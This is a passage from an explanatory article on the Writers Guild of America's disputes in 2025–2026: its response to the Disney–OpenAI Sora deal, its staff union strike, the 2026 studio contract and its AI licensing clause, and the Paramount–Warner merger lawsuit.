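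One day earlier, Disney had accused Google of infringing its copyrights on a "massive scale" and demanded that it stop. A copyright owner can consistently object to one company's unlicensed use and sell a licence to another. But the deal was less welcome to the Guild, which had been asking the studios to fight AI companies and now saw one of the largest become OpenAI's partner and investor.

The board of WGA West and the council of WGA East wrote to their members the same day. Writers Guild of America East's *WGA on Disney-Sora Licensing Deal* (2025) lists Mulroney first among the 19 signatories from the West. They wrote that OpenAI had trained its systems on "vast libraries" of stolen work, and that Disney's announcement "appears to sanction its theft of our work". They approved of Disney's demand to Google. They promised to meet Disney and examine the terms, including how far users' videos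 drew on the work of Guild members, but did not ask Disney to cancel the deal. Mulroney signed the letter with 42 others, so it is evidence of her position but not necessarily of how she would have put it herself.

The signatories could insist on a meeting under the 2023 contract, and wrote that the Guild had been holding such meetings annually.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, responded more calmly. It had met Disney and OpenAI about the terms beforehand, and described "months of frank discussions" with OpenAI about actors' consent to the use of their names, likenesses and performances. The exclusion of recognisable actors had been one of its main demands. It said it would monitor whether Disney kept its promise of ethical and responsible use, and it too objected to Google's safeguards. Actors have a personal claim to their faces and voices, which Disney could not simply license away, but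 writers had no comparable claim to the characters, and the deal offered them no similar exclusion.

The partnership lasted little more than three months. On March 24, 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that OpenAI was dropping Sora to simplify its range of products, six months after launching it as a separate app. That reason is unrelated to the Guild's protest. Bloomberg also reported that the deal was entirely in stock warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price), with no cash licensing fee for writers to share even if they had established a right to do so.

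Disney came closest to answering the Guild in its statement on the end of the deal, which BusinessDay quoted. The company said it would keep working with AI platforms while "responsibly embracing new technologies that respect IP and the rights of creators", which left it free to license its characters to another AI company.

### The staff strike

When Sora closed, the Guild had been in a labour dispute with its own employees for five weeks. The Writers Guild Staff Union (WGSU) represented 115 people, about 70 percent of the Guild's staff, who worked in areas such as legal, communications and residuals. They had organised in April 2025 under the Pacific Northwest Staff Union, which represents employees of unions and non-profits. The Guild agreed to recognise their union on the day they asked, and its board congratulated them.

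Negotiations over a first contract began that September and went badly. Davies reported in *Weeks before studio negotiations, the Writers Guild of America's staff union* that in January 82 percent of the staff union's members had authorised a strike. They walked out on February 17, 2026, a month before the Guild was due to open talks with the studios.

#### Bad faith or a slow first contract

In TheWrap's *WGA West Staff Goes on Strike Against Union Management*, the WGSU accused management of watching workers for union activity, firing union supporters and "surface bargaining", or negotiating without intending to agree. It had already filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law. According to TheWrap's *Writers Guild Staffers Take to the Picket Lines*, the charge concerned an employee the Guild fired the day before the union went public.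 The WGSU said the Guild had fired two more members in retaliation in November.

The Guild called the charges meritless and answered them in detail in *WGAW's Staff Union Negotiations*. It said it had fired the first employee for poor performance before the organising drive began, and the other two for cause. It had offered to let an arbitrator decide whether those two dismissals were justified, but the staff union refused. In response to the charge of surface bargaining, the Guild cited 21 sessions and seven comprehensive proposals, and said first contracts take a long time because the two sides have to negotiate every clause from scratch.

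The number of meetings and the improved offers are evidence against the charge of surface bargaining, although an employer can meet often without intending to settle the most important issues. The offer of arbitration also helps the Guild's case on two of the dismissals. It did not cover the first, which came a day before the union became public. That timing gave the staff an understandable reason for suspicion.

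#### Pay, job security and AI

The WGSU said that 64 percent of its members earned less than $84,850 a year. The Guild spent about $9 million a year on their salaries, or roughly $78,000 each. On March 11 it offered $800,000 more for the first year, with raises of 4 percent backdated to January, 4 percent in August 2026 and 4 percent in August 2027. The Guild described the first-year increase as at least 7 percent, a figure that included 3 percent the staff had already received.

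The staff union turned this down. According to the Guild, the union was holding out for the right to strike during the contract, reinstatement of the three dismissed employees, and an expiry date close to the Guild's next studio negotiations in 2029. The date mattered because a staff strike does the most damage when the Guild is preparing to bargain. The WGSU described its aims differently, asking for predictable promotions and pay, security in layoffs, and a lawful clause on when staff could strike, according to TheWrap's *Writers Guild Staff Union Delivers ‘Strike-Ending’ Contract Proposal to WGA West* (2026).

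The Guild and its staff were less divided over AI. The Guild promised that its use of AI would not reduce the number of staff positions, a stronger promise than writers got in Article 72 of the 2023 contract. It objected to a staff proposal that could have stopped it from using AI to track calls, attendance or the handling of confidential information.

#### Mulroney's letter and Stutzman's job

The strike closed the Guild's headquarters and led it to cancel the Los Angeles ceremony of the Writers Guild Awards, planned for March 8. In a letter quoted in TheWrap's *WGA West Boosts Offer to Striking Staff Union, but Deal Is Rejected* (2026), Mulroney wrote that she respected the staff's right to strike but that the nominees deserved "an uncomplicated celebration". The Guild would not ask them or their guests to cross a picket line. WGA East, whose staff have a separate contract, held its ceremony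 in New York as planned.

Eight days after the cancelled ceremony, striking Guild staff picketed outside SAG-AFTRA's headquarters while the Guild's negotiators met the studios inside, according to TheWrap's *Writers Guild Staffers Picket Union’s First Day of Contract Negotiations* (2026). Ellen Stutzman, the Guild's executive director, had told members that the committee would bargain anyway because it had a duty to get writers the best contract it could. This was a reasonable choice with the contract about to expire, although the Guild had considered a picket line unacceptable at its awards dinner.

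Stutzman, not Mulroney, was responsible for handling the dispute with the staff. The Guild's constitution puts the executive director in charge of its employees, and the Guild said that the board had no part in negotiating their contract, though Stutzman kept it informed. The strikers addressed their open letter to Stutzman and complained that she had missed a bargaining session. The board had some influence, since it had appointed her, and members had confirmed her by 2,279 votes to 72 in 2024. But Mulroney's only known part was the awards letter, and there is little basis for crediting or blaming her for particular offers.

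#### The settlement

The Guild reached its agreement with the studios in early April while its staff were still on strike. It then accused strikers of shoving its outside lawyer and described protests at Stutzman's home as "absolutely unacceptable". On April 28 it declared an impasse, refused to bring in an arbitrator and said its April 8 offer was final.

After several more days of talks, the guild and its staff union reached a tentative agreement in early May, on the strike's 79th day, according to TheWrap's *Writers Guild Staff Union Reaches Tentative Agreement With WGA* (2026). The lowest salary would rise from $43,000 to $57,000. All staff would get raises of at least 12 percent over three years, including 8 percent in 2026. They would also get protection from unjustified dismissal, a grievance procedure and a guarantee that AI, temporary workers or contractors would not replace them.

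Those general pay rises match what the Guild offered on March 11. The Guild first proposed 3 percent a year, so the strike may well have won the staff more money in its first three weeks. The later gains were mostly in job security, especially a role for seniority in layoffs, which the Guild added after its "final" offer. The staff accepted a no-strike clause, with wording that both sides said protected workers' right to act together. The WGSU's list of main gains did not include the reinstatement of the three dismissed employees or an expiry date near the 2029 studio talks. The union's bargaining committee recommended the contract to members, whose approval would end the strike.

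## The 2026 studio contract and the months since

The Guild and the studios opened talks on a new MBA on March 16, 2026, and agreed on one by April 4, almost four weeks before the old contract expired. As president, Mulroney automatically had a seat on the negotiating committee. According to the Writers Guild of America West, Ellen Stutzman was chief negotiator, and the committee's co-chairs were the television writer Danielle Sanchez-Witzel and John August, who had run the screenwriting subcommittee with Mulroney.

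The Guild wanted more money for its health plan, higher streaming residuals, stronger AI protections, larger writers' rooms and better terms for writers working on pilots. Few observers expected it to strike, since so many members were short of work. In an interview with Davies for *'They're willing to fight.' WGA leaders brace for tough negotiations*, Mulroney said members had often shown that they were "willing to fight for what we need". She also hoped the AMPTP had learned from 2023 and would quickly make a fair deal, which would give companies and writers some stability.

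Stutzman argued that the studios could afford a fair deal, since they had come through the move from cable to streaming "very well" and Paramount was spending $81 billion to buy Warner Bros. The bid made it harder for the studios to say they couldn't afford it, although raising money for a takeover is different from having it to spend on writers every year.

### Why the Health Fund came first

The Health Fund lost $122 million over 2023 and 2024, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* (2026). Its income from studio contributions falls when writers work less, and more than 1,300 television writing jobs disappeared between 2023 and 2024. The cost of in-network care had also risen by 13 percent a year since 2019.

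The WGA, as the two Writers Guilds jointly call themselves, says in its summary of the contract that a writer had to earn nearly $190,000 a year for the contributions to cover the average cost of a writer's care. But a writer could qualify for coverage with earnings of $46,759. Ceilings on contributions, some of which had barely changed in decades, also limited the fund's income. For example, a studio that paid a screenwriter $400,000 for a film contributed on only $250,000 of it.

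### Four years in exchange for health money

The studios had a new chief negotiator, Greg Hessinger, who had become president of the AMPTP in March 2025. According to studio insiders in TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood's Labor Talks*, his first proposal included a "significant and meaningful" increase in health contributions, in the hope that the Guild would accept a contract longer than the usual three years. The Guild pressed for more, and the studios raised their offer in the final days.

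The negotiating committee approved the deal unanimously, according to Fortune (2026). It runs from May 2, 2026, to May 1, 2030. WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* says the Guild agreed to four years to get the health contributions. August pointed out that the Guild had also accepted four-year contracts in the 1960s and 1970s and later returned to three-year ones.

The Guild projects at least $321 million in additional contributions over the four years, of which $280 million is new money from the companies. The other $41 million comes from contributions for paid parental leave, which the Guild says have far exceeded the benefit's cost. Mulroney had cited that benefit when she recommended the 2020 contract. In 2017, the last time the Guild sought more for the Health Fund, it won a projected $66 million over three years, about a third as much per year as the new company money.

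The studios' contribution rises from 13 percent of covered earnings to 16.25 percent in May 2026 and 16.75 percent a year later. The cap on covered earnings for each writer on a screen project rises in steps from $250,000 to $400,000 in May 2028. If the Mulroneys together earned $800,000 for a screenplay, the studio would contribute $67,000 for each of them under the 2028 terms, compared with $32,500 under the old ones.

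Writers probably accepted smaller raises in exchange for some of this. Most minimums rise 1.5 percent in the first year and 3 percent in each of the next three. That compounds to 10.9 percent, or about 2.6 percent a year, compared with 4.2 percent a year under the 2023 contract. If the pension plan's actuary forecasts trouble, the Guild can also divert to pensions up to half a percentage point of each of the 2028 and 2029 raises.

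### What members will pay

Members will pay more for their coverage, and some will find it harder to keep. The table shows the main changes to the existing plan, as the WGA and TheWrap describe them.

| | Spring 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly premium for a single writer | $0 | $75 |
| Monthly premium with several dependents | $50 | $200 |
| Individual deductible | $400 | $500 |
| Yearly limit on a person's in-network costs | $1,000 | $2,500 |
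| Earnings needed to qualify | $46,759 | $53,773, from July |
| Earnings needed for the first extended-coverage point | Same as to qualify | $200,000 |
| Points needed for three months of extended coverage | 2.5 | 4 |

A new alternative plan will cost $25 to $75 a month, with no in-network deductible, but it has a narrower choice of doctors and requires referrals to specialists.

August defended the new earnings threshold to TheWrap. He said it was a compromise that had prevented a larger increase, and that the negotiators had spent an hour working out how a member would reach it. He said a staff writer in a ten-week writers' room would earn enough, as would someone hired for a page-one rewrite, which replaces almost an entire script. August's examples assume that the writer has found work, and the second holds only for a high-budget film, where the minimum fee is $57,500, compared with $31,500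 for a low-budget film. Two writers who split the higher fee would also fall short if the fund counted only each writer's share.

The change to extended coverage may hurt writers more. Writers earn points toward this coverage and, once they have saved ten, can use them to stay insured between jobs. A writer earning $60,000 has until now received one point a year, but will receive none from 2027. Also from 2027, ten points will provide seven and a half months of coverage on the existing plan instead of a year, though they will still provide a year on the cheaper plan.

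When members ratified the contract, Mulroney said it "returns our Health Fund to a sustainable path". That is plausible but depends heavily on medical costs. At the new rate, a writer earning about $147,000 generates as much in contributions as one earning $190,000 did before. If costs keep rising by 13 percent a year, they will cancel that gain in just over two years. The higher ceilings and members' own payments give the fund more room to absorb rising costs, unless employment falls further.

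### Rewrites and free work

The contract also addressed free work, which Mulroney and August had begun campaigning against in 2017. Studios must now guarantee a second paid step to writers paid up to 225 percent of the minimum for a first draft, up from 200 percent. For an adaptation on a high-budget film, the new limit is roughly $236,000 in the first year.

On a high-budget film, the new minimum for a page-one rewrite is about $11,000 higher than the ordinary rewrite minimum. It applies only if the writer's contract calls the job a page-one rewrite, so a studio can avoid paying it by calling the job something else, unless the writer has enough leverage to object.

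Studios must also tell producers that only the people named in a writer's contract may request a rewrite or accept a finished script. Producers often ask writers for unpaid drafts before the studio sees anything. TheWrap described the requirement as a rule forbidding such requests, but the contract excludes it from arbitration, so the Guild has no ready way to enforce it.

### The AI licensing clause

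August went into the talks arguing that if studios let AI companies use scripts to generate new material, "we are owed money". He told Davies that Disney's deal with OpenAI showed that studios intended to make money this way. His argument resembles the case for residuals, since licensing a script for AI would be another sale of the writer's work. He expected the studios to reply that it was too early for rules, and said the Guild would be sceptical because DVDs and the internet had already transformed writers' pay.

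It would be hard to measure what one script contributes to an AI system trained on millions of texts. But a studio that sells access to its scripts receives a specific sum, and the two sides could negotiate a share of it without measuring each script's contribution.

The Guild won notice and a meeting. Article 72.G.2, in the memorandum of agreement published by WGA (2026), requires a studio to notify the Guild in writing when it grants a "GAI License". GAI is short for generative AI. A licence counts only if it meets all these conditions:

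- The studio grants it to a company with which it has no affiliation.
- The licence provides for compensation to the studio.
- It covers the use of literary material written under the Guild's contract.
- The purpose of that use is to train a GAI system that can create new outputs.
- The system is commercially available and open to the public.

If the Guild asks, the studio must meet with it to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any", subject to confidentiality agreements. The words "if any" allow the studio to offer writers nothing. The clause sets no deadline for the notice, so the studio can give it after signing, and the Guild may learn of a licence too late to influence it. The Guild could probably go to arbitration if a studio gave no notice, but it has no agreed rate to enforce.

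#### Three ways to train on a script

If a studio licensed its scripts for $50 million to an independent AI company to train a public chatbot, and the licence met every condition, the Guild would receive notice and could ask for a share of the money on behalf of the writers. The studio would have to discuss the request but could then refuse it.

This clause would not require a studio to give notice if it trained its own model on the same scripts for its employees to use, because there would be no outside company, licence fee or public product. The exclusion of affiliates also matters for a company like Amazon, which owns a studio and develops AI models. The Guild could still ask about such projects at the twice-yearly meetings it won in 2023 and argue that the training violated writers' rights, a question the 2023 contract left open.

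If an AI company copied the scripts without permission, the clause would not apply either, because no studio would have granted a licence. The dispute would be over copyright, which the studios usually own. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the US government has argued in litigation against OpenAI that training on copyrighted text should not in itself count as infringement. If courts agree, AI companies will have less reason to pay for licences, and the Guild may have few licences to discuss.

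#### Scripts and finished films

In its summary, the WGA says the new requirements cover scripts "or the produced projects based on those scripts", but the contract refers only to literary material. The WGA adds that the contract's wording controls if the two differ.

The difference could decide whether the clause covers the deals that worried writers most. A company building a video generator may want a studio's films more than its screenplays. The Guild could argue that training on a film also uses the script behind it, but a studio could reply that the contract names only the script. Even the Disney-OpenAI deal might not have required notice, because Disney licensed characters for users' videos, which may not count as licensing scripts for training.

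### The vote and the criticism of the AI terms

WGA (2026) announced on April 24 that members had approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90.4 percent in favor. In the 2023 ratification, 8,525 members voted and 90 opposed the contract, so the number of voters fell by 44 percent while votes against grew fivefold. The lower turnout is unsurprising, since the 2023 vote followed a long strike. Higher health costs are one obvious possible reason for the added opposition, though the count doesn't record members' reasons.

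The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* (2026) complained that the contract summary was "fairly light" on AI and made licensing only slightly more onerous for studios. The negotiators told TheWrap that the 2023 protections had largely kept up with the technology, so they had focused on licensing. The licensing talks stalled quickly. OpenAI abandoned Sora eight days after negotiations opened, and the AMPTP cited the collapse of the Disney deal as evidence that studios had no serious licensing business yet.

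The Guild had good reason to put a health plan that was losing millions ahead of payments from a market that barely existed. But the studios' argument was close to the one August had said the Guild would distrust. If licences brought in no money, promising to share the proceeds would have cost the studios nothing at the time. They had reason to refuse only if they thought the money might come later, and writers cannot reopen the contract until 2030. The criticism is therefore a fair description of the AI terms, but it doesn't show that the Guild could have won better ones without giving up some of the health money.

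In their 2023 contracts, actors won rights to consent and payment when a studio makes a digital replica of them, and directors won a promise that generative AI would not take over their duties. Writers have no comparable right to refuse, or be paid for, the use of their scripts to train AI. But according to TheWrap, the writers' rules on AI writing had held up since 2023, while synthetic performers such as Tilly Norwood had exposed gaps in the actors' terms.

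### The lawsuit against the Paramount merger

Mulroney's next major public dispute was over the sale of Warner Bros. to Paramount, which had taken the deal from Netflix. On July 14, a day after a group of state attorneys general sued to stop the merger, the two Writers Guilds filed their own suit. In WGA East's *WGA Files Lawsuit to Block Paramount-Warner Bros. Discovery Merger* (2026), Mulroney said the combined firm would be the country's largest buyer of original film and television programming. She said this would threaten "the livelihoods of entertainment workers" and the variety of what they make.

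In the lawsuit, the Guild argued that the merged company could pay writers less and make fewer films and series because one fewer studio would be bidding for their work. It identified three affected markets: writing for films expected to be major hits, writing for series, and overall deals, under which a studio pays for a writer's services over a period of time. The Guild compared the case with a 2022 court decision that blocked the merger of the publishers Penguin Random House and Simon & Schuster, which would have reduced competition for authors' books.

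David Ellison, Paramount's chief executive, said the combined studios would release 30 films a year. Written By responded that Disney had made fewer films after buying Fox, an example Mulroney had also used against the Netflix bid. The Disney merger is a reason to doubt Ellison's promise, but it doesn't prove that Paramount would also make fewer films.

On July 24, the companies agreed to wait until the cases ended or until June 1, 2027, whichever came first, according to WGA (2026). The Guild said it would keep fighting, but it settled on September 21. Fuster (2026), in *WGA Settles Paramount Merger Lawsuit for 5-Year CBS Layoff Pause*, reported that Paramount would pay $17.5 million to the writers' health plan, cover the Guild's legal fees and refrain from layoffs in CBS News' broadcast division.

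The Guild said it still believed the merger would hurt writers, but it could not spend millions of dollars on a trial after the states had settled. The states had obtained a promise of $1.5 billion in additional US film production over five years, along with $47.5 million for training and career development. Critics called those terms too weak (Grantham-Philips and Sisak, 2026, *States settle lawsuit over Paramount-Warner merger, clearing key hurdle*). The Guild's own settlement helps the Health Fund and some news workers but does not restore a competing buyer for scripts.

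### AI after the contract

By early December 2026, the Guild had not announced any notice of a GAI License. A studio may have given notice privately, since the clause does not require publication and allows confidential talks. The Guild also continued its court fight against unlicensed AI training. It says it joined WGA East, SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Musicians on September 29 in filing a friend-of-the-court brief in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. Earlier that month, the Authors Guild and its co-plaintiffs had asked the judge to rule that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed authors' copyrights by pirating their works and copying them for training (Authors Guild, 2026).

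The Guild has not announced a new position on legislation since the contract. It had already endorsed a federal disclosure bill that could let writers find out when a developer had trained on their scripts without a licence. Article 72 does not require the studios to report such training, and they may not know about it.
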